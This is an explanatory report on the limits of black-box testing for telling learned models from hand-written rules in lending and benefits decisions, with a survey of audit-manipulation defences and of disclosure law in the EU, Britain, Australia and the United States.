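Suppose a tester submits 500 different loan applications and records the answers. A person could write a rule that gives exactly those answers, if necessary with one line for each application and a last line for everyone else. A computer could also fit a decision tree to the same answers by adding questions until the tree got all 500 right. The answers alone therefore can't prove whether a written rule or a learned model produced them. Another 5,000 applications wouldn't help, because the same argument applies to any finite number.

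Even testing every possible input can't show whether a system's rules were learned or written by hand. The small frozen model in the first section had only 240 possible inputs. A tester who submitted all 240 would know exactly how the system behaves, but a committee could have filled in the same table by hand. The same problem arises in practice with the rating table of the US insurer Allstate, which is a learned model stored as a rule.

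Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) prove a general version of this limit in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*. They describe a system as the set of input-output pairs it can produce. A test reveals some of those pairs, so testing can show that the system can behave in certain ways, but never that it can't also behave in others. Testing can therefore refute a claim only if the claim rules out some behaviour. For example, one contradiction refutes the claim "this system never gives two answers to the same case", but no number of matching answers verifies it. A claim that the system can do something, such as "this system can approve a self-employed applicant", can be verified by one approval but not refuted by any number of refusals.

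No number of correct answers can prove that an operator applies its published rule. Testing cannot prove or disprove the claim that a person wrote the criteria, because any set of answers is consistent with it.

Hardly anyone would write a rule with 500 arbitrary lines. Testers rely on this in practice, but they know it from experience of how people write rules and could not learn it from the system's answers alone. Such outside knowledge can make testing very powerful. If a tester knows that a lender uses a single income threshold that is a multiple of 1,000 up to 100,000, she can find it with seven queries. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) warns that without strong assumptions a tester can never be sure she has inferred a hidden system correctly, and that such assumptions are typically unrealistic.

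Software that explains individual decisions doesn't establish whether a learned model made them. The method in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) fits a small, readable model to a system's answers for cases similar to the one being explained, then turns that model into a rule. It makes no assumption about whether the system is a learned model, a set of expert rules or a mixture, so an explanation such as "refused because income is below 30,000" can come from a neural network.

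### Is the system close to a simple one?

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how queries can show whether a system is close to some simple function. *Distribution-Free Testing of Decision Lists with a Sublinear Number of Queries* (2024) calls a function "ε-far" from a class if it differs from every member of the class on at least a share ε of cases, weighting each case by how often it occurs. Suppose a lender claims to refuse only applicants with incomes below 30,000, but its system also refuses 2% of applicants for other reasons. The system differs from that one-input rule on 2% of cases, so a test with ε set at 5% can pass it.

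The best-understood test checks whether a function depends on at most k of its inputs. According to *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018), the computer scientist Eric Blais found a test that needs on the order of

k/ε + k log k

queries. It always accepts a function that depends on k inputs or fewer, and it rejects a function that is ε-far from all of these at least two-thirds of the time. For three inputs and an ε of 5%, the formula gives about 65, which the tester must multiply by a constant that the theory leaves open. The number of fields on the form doesn't appear in the formula, so a form with 400 fields needs no more queries than one with 40. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) adds that, for a fixed ε, no test can do better by more than a constant factor.

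A simplified version shows how this is possible. A lender's form has 40 fields, and the lender says that only income, debts and time in job matter. The tester fills in one form at random. She copies those three entries to a second form and fills in its other 37 fields at random. If the two forms get different results, at least one of the 37 fields matters. She then makes half of the differing fields match and tries again. After at most six such steps, she has two forms that differ in a single field and get different results, which refutes the lender's claim.

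If the two forms get the same result, she starts again with a new pair. When every function of those three inputs disagrees with the system on at least 5% of forms, each new pair has at least a 5% chance of getting different results. The chance of 59 matching pairs in a row is then at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So after 59 matching pairs (118 queries), she can conclude with 95% confidence that some function of the three inputs agrees with the system on more than 95% of forms like these.

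Testing with random forms can miss a field that matters only for a combination of answers that is common among real applicants but rare among random forms. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) describes a test whose guarantee holds for any mix of cases, using roughly k/ε queries, but the tester then needs a sample of real cases. Most of this theory also assumes yes-or-no inputs. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) extends it to numerical inputs such as income, using roughly (k log k)/ε queries.

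Tests for other simple classes cost more or guarantee less.

| Simple class | Known result | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on at most k inputs | About k/ε + k log k queries are enough | The length of the form doesn't matter |
| Monotone in n yes-or-no inputs | Needs almost √n queries | Longer forms take more queries, but not in proportion |
| Decision list (a chain of if-then-else statements) | Needs at least about √n queries if the result must hold for any mix of cases | Even a familiar form of written rule is harder to check on a longer form |
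| Decision tree of depth d | The test reliably rejects only functions far from every tree of depth d² | Many fairly complicated systems may pass |

The monotonicity result comes from *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and it nearly matches the number of queries the best known method uses. The result for trees comes from *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2021). A tree of depth 4 makes at most four checks per applicant. The 2021 paper's test separates such trees only from systems that are far from every tree of depth 16, which can have 65,536 endpoints.

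Standard tests also guarantee no particular result for a system just outside the class, such as a three-criteria rule with a few data-entry errors. *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism* (2016) describes tests that accept such systems. The simplest needs roughly k^k/ε queries for k inputs, which is feasible for three inputs but not for ten.

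Property testing can catch an operator who uses more criteria than it admits to, but not one who fitted a model to data using only the admitted criteria. For example, a fitted scorecard with three characteristics passes a test of whether decisions depend on at most three inputs, and so does a written rule with three criteria. A benefits code with hundreds of pages of exceptions fails the same test even though its rules are written, as would a neural network.

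### How evidence adds up

Since no set of answers can settle the origin of a system, a tester has to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system is a learned model, divided by its probability if the system is a written rule. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a lender uses a learned model, which is odds of 1 to 4. She finds an income cut-off at 27,340 and judges this ten times as likely under a learned model as under a written rule. The odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises to 10/14, or about 71%.

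| Probability before | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on numbers that are usually guesses. To justify the ratio of 10, she would need to know how often committees choose cut-offs like 27,340. A sceptic who starts at 5% and puts the ratio at 3 would reach 14% from the same evidence.

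She could also easily count the same evidence twice. A second cut-off at 33,815 would add little to the first, because a lender that raises its written thresholds with inflation every year would have non-round numbers everywhere. Multiplying by 10 again would bring her to 96%, which is too high. She can multiply the ratios only if the observations are independent both when the lender uses written rules and when it uses a learned model.

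Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a lender uses a learned model rather than fixed rules. If both systems would make the same decision on every applicant, queries can't change her estimate, but documents can. If she finds a contract with a supplier of machine-learning software, and considers this 50 times as likely with a learned model as with fixed rules, her estimate rises to 93%.

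She can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop testing. Suppose changing an irrelevant detail alters the result 10% of the time under a learned model, and 1% of the time under the published rule because of data errors. Each altered result multiplies the odds of a learned model by 10, and each unaltered one by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. She could stop once the product of these factors rises above 19 or falls below 1/19, which keeps both kinds of error to about 5%. She could then stop in favour of the learned model after two altered results within the first 19 trials, or in favour of the rule after 31 unaltered results in a row.

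*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) develops a method of this kind for auditing whether the gap in approval rates between two groups exceeds a legal tolerance. When the gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often remained inconclusive within a realistic number of queries. Testers can expect the same problem with a system that behaves almost like its published rule.

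Someone must also decide which side has to produce the evidence. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur compare a legal presumption to the null hypothesis of a statistical test, which stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. If the operator is presumed to apply its published rule, a claimant with an inconclusive result loses. If the operator had to show that it applies the rule, the same result would count against the operator.

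### Identifying the family of a hidden model

Likelihood ratios are more convincing when they come from an experiment. *Cracking black-box models* (2024) provides the data to calculate some for the related task of identifying what kind of learning technique produced a hidden model.

The researchers trained one model from each of 11 families, such as decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression, on each of 25 public datasets, which gave them 275 hidden models. For each hidden model, they generated 100 random cases per input feature and recorded the model's answers. They trained one surrogate model from each family on those answers, then generated a second set of cases of the same size and measured how well each surrogate agreed with the hidden model. For a form with 20 fields, this procedure takes 4,000 queries.

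They measured agreement on yes-or-no answers and other labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two systems agree on 90% of cases and each approves 80% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. When the hidden model also gave probabilities, they compared these directly.

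The simplest way to guess a model's family is to choose the family of the surrogate that agrees with it most closely. This was right about 31% of the time, compared with 9% for random guesses. Decision trees, for example, often looked like random forests, which are made of trees. The researchers did better when they trained a second model to predict the family from all 11 agreement scores. On datasets not used in training, this model was right 40.7% of the time with labels only, 45.5% with probabilities and 50.5% with both. An outsider who sees only approvals and refusals could use only the labels-only version.

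The best version correctly identified 14 of the 25 random forests, but it also mistook 13 of the 250 other models for random forests. A "random forest" verdict is therefore about 10.8 times as likely when the model is a random forest as when it isn't (14/25 against 13/250). If an auditor had initially put the chance of a random forest at 20%, this verdict would raise that estimate to about 73%.

In a trial on ten datasets, accuracy rose when the number of queries per feature increased from 10 to 100, but 1,000 queries were no better than 100. The researchers suggest that with enough data every surrogate imitates the hidden model well, so the surrogates become harder to tell apart.

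Earlier work helps explain why the method works. In *Family and Prejudice*, Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues compared 65 learning techniques and found that models trained on the same data mostly agree where there are many training examples and diverge where there are few. Random queries reach many of these sparse areas, but a lender would find such applications very odd, especially if it received 4,000 of them.

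All 275 hidden models were learned, so the study did not test whether anyone can tell a learned model from a written rule. If an auditor used this method on a written rule, the method would still return one of the 11 families, perhaps decision trees, which, like written rules, apply cut-offs to one input at a time. *Family and Prejudice* also compared only learned models. Researchers could test the distinction directly by asking loan officers to write rules for the same datasets, mixing these with the trained models and counting how often the method separated the two kinds. Some of the rules would have to be long and some of the models small, or the method might only be separating simple systems from complex ones.

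### When the operator knows about the test

An operator that knows about a test may answer the test queries differently from real ones. Cen and Alur list as an advantage of black-box audits that they show how an AI system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the operator runs the same system for the auditor and the public. Most research on this problem concerns regulators who measure gaps in approval rates, but the remedies could also protect a test of whether decisions follow a published rule.

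Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof framework (2022) covers an operator that changes its model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework's assumptions. The auditor knows which class of models the operator uses, such as linear models. The operator can't change an answer it has given, because the auditor could repeat the query and notice. The auditor keeps choosing queries until all the models in the class that fit the answers have nearly the same approval gap. If the operator then switches to another of these models, the gap can change by no more than a small amount that the auditor chose in advance.

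Choosing queries carefully helps an auditor only if the class of possible models is fairly inflexible. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the class can fit any data, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling, because one answer carries no information about any other case. The approval gap, the difference in approval rates between two groups, can range from −1 to 1. After an auditor has queried 10% of the people in each group, models that fit every answer can still have gaps that differ by 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. An auditor who doesn't know the class is in the same position, since she can't exclude any model that fits the answers. The approach therefore offers little to someone trying to find out whether there is a hidden model at all.

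Another approach, described in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), gives the auditor a set of cases with known correct outcomes. An honest system should make few errors on them, so the auditor flags any system that exceeds a set error limit. The chance of catching a dishonest operator depends on how far the known outcomes are from satisfying the fairness test. It is zero if they satisfy the test perfectly and 100% if the distance equals the error limit. These guarantees assume that every honest system stays within the limit.

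Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the auditor must keep this knowledge private, because an operator that has it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. This is a problem for tests of a published rule, because the operator can also use the rule to work out the correct answer to every case.

An auditor can avoid this weakness by comparing test answers with decisions that real people received. She might collect 50 decision letters from volunteers, include the same 50 cases in a test of 400, and look for differences. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the chance of finding at least one:

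1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

Here m is the number of altered answers, n is the size of the test, k is the number of cases with known results, and q is the chance that the operator doesn't recognise one of those cases. If the operator alters 20 of the 400 answers and q is 80%, the chance of detection is 87% with 50 known cases and 34% with ten. A difference between a known result and the test answer still needs checking, because the operator may have changed its rule openly between the letter and the test.

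Their main proposal is for the operator to record its answers to a large set of cases, and for the auditor to retrieve only some of them by a cryptographic method that hides which ones she chose. On a dataset of US defendants, their formulas imply that an operator trying to hide half of the gap between racial groups would alter about 6.7% of its answers instead of 2.8%. With 20 known cases and the same q, the chance of detection rises from 37% to 67%. Altering 6.7% would give the operator an 80% chance of passing, but the proof doesn't show that fewer alterations would fail. Detection also remained very unlikely on one dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases. The method requires the operator's cooperation, so it suits a regulator much better than a claimant.

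A binding commitment stops an operator from switching systems unnoticed. Before the test, the operator publishes a digest, a short code calculated from its model or its table of answers. The digest doesn't reveal the contents, and the operator can't in practice find different contents that match it. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince the auditor, without revealing the model, that an answer came from the committed one. If customers' decisions come with such proofs too, the auditor knows that the same system answered both customers and testers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues note that these methods give strong guarantees but usually need the operator's active cooperation and sometimes a lot of computing.

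A commitment to a 240-row table is equally valid whether a committee or an algorithm filled in the rows. Some protocols provide some evidence of where rules came from by proving facts about how an operator trained a decision tree, but an operator that denies having a learned model is unlikely to offer such a proof.

All these remedies also depend on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers joint audits in which one participant secretly works for the operator. A campaign that pools data from volunteers faces a similar risk, since a single volunteer could submit false results.

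### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

These limits have led to a dispute over what outside testing is good for. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors often need more than inputs and outputs. White-box access lets them examine a model's internals, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer made and used the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, responded to the paper's five objections one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

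| Objection to black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors must guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical records she can get, which show how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately | An audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass discrimination tests and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good range of tests |
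| Explanations from black-box methods are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| Results give little help in fixing failures | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did them would have a conflict of interest |

The two sides agree about the facts on three of the five points: black-box access doesn't locate faults, explain decisions reliably or help much with repairs. They disagree about whether an audit has to do these things. Casper and colleagues define audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well "models and methods" meet specific criteria. They therefore want to assess how the developer built the system, too. For O'Neil, an audit establishes whether a system is causing meaningful harm to the people it affects.

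Their disagreement about inputs is more substantial. Historical records can't show how a system will treat a kind of applicant who has never applied. This matters a great deal for general-purpose language models, which Casper and colleagues discuss at length, because users can type anything and a rare failure may be dangerous, but it matters less for a lender with a fixed form and a million past decisions. O'Neil's method also depends on getting those decisions from the company, sometimes because a regulator requires it. This is much more access than a claimant with a web form has, and more than what Casper and colleagues call black-box access, which is the ability to submit queries.

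*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and that whether they need more depends on the context. Companies often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

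Whether a person or an algorithm chose a lender's criteria matters when a legal duty or an operator's public statement depends on the answer, though by O'Neil's standard it hardly matters otherwise, as long as nobody is harmed. When it does matter, black-box testing is not enough. Cen and Alur acknowledge that such testing can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. White-box access may also fail, because the code for a scorecard fitted to data looks just like the code for one written by a committee. An auditor would need outside-the-box evidence, such as the data an analyst used to fit the points.

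## What must operators disclose in Europe, Britain and Australia?

Testing can't show where a system's criteria came from, so an outsider may have to ask the operator, and several laws require it to answer. Whether an operator that denies using a learned model must still answer depends on what triggers the duty. Data protection law in the EU and Britain covers decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement, whatever kind of program it runs. Australia's new rules also cover programs that only help with a decision. By contrast, the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to software that counts as artificial intelligence, which excludes most programs with human-written rules.

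### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

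Nothing in this depends on machine learning. A ten-line program that refuses incomes below 30,000 is automated processing, and so is a neural network.

Under Articles 13 and 14, an operator that makes such decisions must tell people so without being asked and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets a person demand the same information in a subject access request, along with a copy of their data. The operator normally has a month to reply and can't charge a fee.

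The right to a copy of the data applies even if a loan officer made the decision, and it covers data the operator generated, such as a credit score. The copy can reveal more than the official explanation. For example, Uber drivers who requested their data received files with columns that never appear in the app. A default probability of 0.0713, or a field that names a supplier's model, would be a strong hint of a learned model, but a score of 75 points would not, because a committee could have set the points.

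A lender therefore gains little under the GDPR by denying that it uses a learned model. It can gain much more by saying that a person made the decision, because then Article 22 and the right to an explanation of the logic may not apply.

### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan, and OQ then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated OQ's credit score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* points out that a bank employee had made the final refusal. Each company could therefore deny making an automated decision, SCHUFA because it only supplied a number and the bank because a human had decided.

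The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a summary by the law firm Bristows. Without this ruling, the agency would know the logic but not have to explain it, while the lender would usually not know it. Bristows adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

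The ruling matters for mixed systems, such as a written rule that refuses every applicant who scores below 620. Even if a person wrote the rule, the agency that supplies the score can owe the applicant an explanation.

She may have to show that the score was decisive, though. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether it was, and whether an exception allowed the scoring. Records pooled from many applicants could help her show this. If a bank's staff approved none of 200 applicants with scores below 500, their review probably added little.

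### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator's explanation did not match its own result. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

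A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to understand her score. The expert listed the data used about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. With that list, an analyst could have tested the formula much as Shipt's workers tested theirs.

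The CJEU asked for less, holding that a person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used, and the operator can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had reported.

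The word "actually" helps anyone who suspects a hidden model, because an operator would not comply by describing a published rule it doesn't apply. But an operator might comply without mentioning a model. "You would have qualified with an income of 32,200" can be true whether a committee chose the cut-off or several hundred decision trees produced it. A requester should therefore ask directly whether anyone fitted the criteria or weights to data, and when. The judgment supports this question because it covers "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, but the CJEU did not decide whether that includes the origin of the criteria.

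The CJEU did reject trade secrecy as a blanket defence. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret. Now an operator that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so an official can check an operator's denial against internal documents even if the person never sees them. The process can be slow. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the CJEU's judgment came more than five years later.

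In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Operators might use this to refuse requests meant to audit a system. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the proposal still had to go through the legislative process as of July 1, 2026, after disagreement delayed a vote planned for late June.

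### What counts as AI under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The recitals, which explain the law's aims, exclude systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

If "infers" meant only computing outputs from inputs, the definition would not separate AI systems from other programs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the word as also covering the building phase, when machine learning derives a model from data. A system doesn't have to adapt after release to meet the definition, so a frozen model still counts. The guidelines are not binding, and they call for judging each system individually. They suggest the following answers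 for the five versions of the loan decision from the first section and for the lookup table.

| System | AI under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | No | People defined every criterion |
| Hand-set scorecard | Probably not | People chose the points |
| Fitted scorecard | Disputed | An algorithm fitted the points, but by a long-established method |
| Boosted trees | Yes | An algorithm derived the criteria from data |
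| LLM | Yes | The same, even if staff wrote its instructions |
| 240-row table copied from a learned model | Arguably | The learning took place before the lender made the table |

The last answer rests on the Commission's view that a system can meet the definition of an AI system even if some elements are present only during development or only during use. An operator who deletes the model and keeps only its answers may therefore still have an AI system, though no court has confirmed this.

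The Act can cover a program even if people wrote all its rules. The Commission counts expert systems as AI, meaning programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have encoded, and gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example. A large benefits program that reasons from encoded regulations might therefore qualify.

The fitted scorecard is the hardest case. One paragraph of the guidelines excludes systems that speed up or imitate well-established optimisation methods, such as "linear or logistic regression methods". CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* takes regression methods themselves to be outside the definition, and Privacy World's *The reAIlity of what an AI system is* (2025) also excludes "traditional statistical models". On that view, a lender could fit a logistic regression to a million past loans and truthfully say it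 doesn't use AI.

But the paragraph can also be read as covering only tools that speed up calculations. Its examples, weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, don't involve decisions about people. Elsewhere the Commission limits "basic data processing" to systems with no learning or modelling at any stage, which excludes a fitted scorecard. Excluding regression would also remove many credit scoring systems from a law that names credit scoring as a high-risk use. The narrower reading seems more convincing, but the wording gives a lender a respectable argument for the broader one.

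### Why an operator might prefer the word "rules"

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, sets prices for life and health insurance, or helps public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages count as high-risk, even if the lender buys them. Car insurance isn't on the list, so the Italian drivers who paid more because of their birthplace would get no high-risk notice or explanation under the Act, even if their insurer used a neural network.

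Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and register their products. The organisations that use them must arrange human oversight and inform the people affected. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems that fall outside the definition of AI are exempt from these rules, so operators have a reason to describe borderline systems as rule-based. This doesn't show that any particular operator has done so.

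Operators can also avoid obligations under the AI Act through an exception for AI that poses no significant risk, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026). The exception does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring normally does. A supplier that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, authorities should be able to request that assessment. A supplier that decides its software isn't AI has no such duty, so there may be no assessment to request.

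Anyone, including a campaign group, can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. The Commission says that whether a system counts as AI under the Act depends on its architecture and functionality, so the operator's label doesn't settle it. To classify a fitted scorecard, though, the authority would need records of how it was built. The 2026 amendment lets equality bodies and other rights agencies obtain documentation through this authority, but that will help less if the operator thought the Act didn't apply and so never produced any.

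### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation to tell people when it uses a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this right covers decisions based on AI output even when a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

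Both duties would require an honest operator to say that it uses AI, and neither applies to a written rule. The 2026 amendment delayed much of their effect.

| Date | Effect for credit, life and health insurance, and benefits |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The Act's general application date, which formally includes Article 86 |
| December 2, 2027 | The high-risk classification and the duty to inform take effect |
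| August 2, 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general application date did not move. The amendment does not explicitly postpone Article 86, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them won't apply until December 2027. A claimant who invokes Article 86 before then will probably be told that no system yet counts as high-risk, though no court has settled the point.

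Older private systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a lender puts a model into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk regime will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant change, so lenders have a reason to change their models as little as possible.

The first court cases may not clarify much. In the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a court in Sofia asks whether a phone company must tell a customer which algorithm and parameters produced her automated bills, and whether judges can demand the source code. A billing program might consist entirely of ordinary rules, and phone bills aren't on the high-risk list. A second case, described by EU Law Radar, concerns whether software that helped a court expert with calculations is high-risk AI. In May, Smith (2026) argued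 in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

A separate duty could help people who suspect that an LLM wrote their refusal letter. Suppliers of systems that generate text must mark the text so that software can recognise it as artificial, with exceptions for tools that only assist with editing. Suppliers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The mark would not show whether a model made the decision, and it may not survive printing.

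### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an operator must consider how far profiling determined the result. A clerk who confirms every recommendation without looking at the file probably would not be meaningfully involved.

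The new rules make automated decisions easier to justify. Strict limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which matters for life and health insurance. In other cases an operator can generally automate the decision if it provides safeguards. It must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. People can still request meaningful information about the logic behind a decision, although the operator only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search for their data.

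These rights apply to both written rules and learned models, so a British lender can't avoid them by denying that it uses a model. It could argue that they don't apply because its staff are meaningfully involved in the decision, and ministers have the power to specify what counts as meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings don't bind British courts, though judges may take them into account. A British applicant therefore can't be sure that a credit agency's score counts as a decision if a bank employee signs the refusal.

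If she thinks the answer to her request is false or incomplete, she can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court. The 2025 Act lets a judge inspect the disputed material before deciding whether she is entitled to it.

Public bodies have an additional duty under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template for describing algorithmic tools. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024 and later extended the requirement to some other public bodies. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. These include statistical models and complex algorithms as well as AI, but probably not a simple income threshold. Each published record describes the tool's purpose, its place in the decision process, and technical details such as the model and data. A claimant could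 therefore learn from a good record whether her benefits agency uses a learned model.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, and departments have published more since. The standard is government policy, not a statute, so a claimant can't enforce it as she can an access request. A missing record is also poor evidence that no model exists, because the department may be late or may have withheld the record for security reasons.

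Anyone can instead send a freedom of information request for the supplier's contract or the department's assessment of the tool. The right covers any recorded information, whether or not the system is automated or learned. The department can refuse on grounds such as fraud prevention or commercial interests, and the requester can appeal. Spain's BOSCO ruling, discussed with the public benefits cases, shows that a similar right can extend to source code.

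### Australia

From December 10, 2026, Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires government agencies and most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to describe certain decisions made with computers in their privacy policies. The requirement applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The law's examples include decisions to grant or refuse a benefit and decisions that affect access to a significant service.

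Australia's Parliament chose the words "computer program" over "artificial intelligence", and the explanatory memorandum says they include pre-programmed rules as well as machine learning. An operator therefore can't avoid disclosure by calling its system rule-based. Having an employee make the final decision doesn't remove the duty either, if the program's contribution is substantial and direct. A score that largely determines whether a bank employee approves a loan would probably meet that test.

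The law covers every hidden model, but the description it requires is brief. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to substantially. It doesn't have to explain the logic or say whether the criteria were learned from data. "We use computer programs to decide loan applications, based on income, debts and repayment history" could be an adequate description of all five versions of the loan decision.

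Anyone can read a privacy policy, but only the person concerned can make a subject access request. Someone who believes an operator's policy leaves out a computer-made decision can complain to the Australian Information Commissioner, who can demand documents. Australians can also request their own personal information, but a company may refuse if the answer would reveal evaluative information from a commercially sensitive decision process. In 2023 the government agreed to create a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made, but the 2024 Act did not include it.

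The new policies may still help outside auditors by showing what information a system uses. Suppose a lender's website lists only income, debts and time in job as its criteria, but its privacy policy includes location data among the information its lending program uses. The published criteria may then be incomplete, and an auditor could start testing by changing the postcode.

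## What must operators disclose in the United States?

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so what people can learn about a decision depends on what they applied for and where they live. Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Broader duties begin in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027.

### What a lender's refusal must contain

Two federal laws govern the adverse action notice, the statement a lender sends when it refuses credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies whatever information the lender used. Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a lender normally must respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the lender's qualifying score isn't specific enough. The reasons must match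 the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies if the lender relied even partly on a credit report. The notice must then name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also tell her the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered her score.

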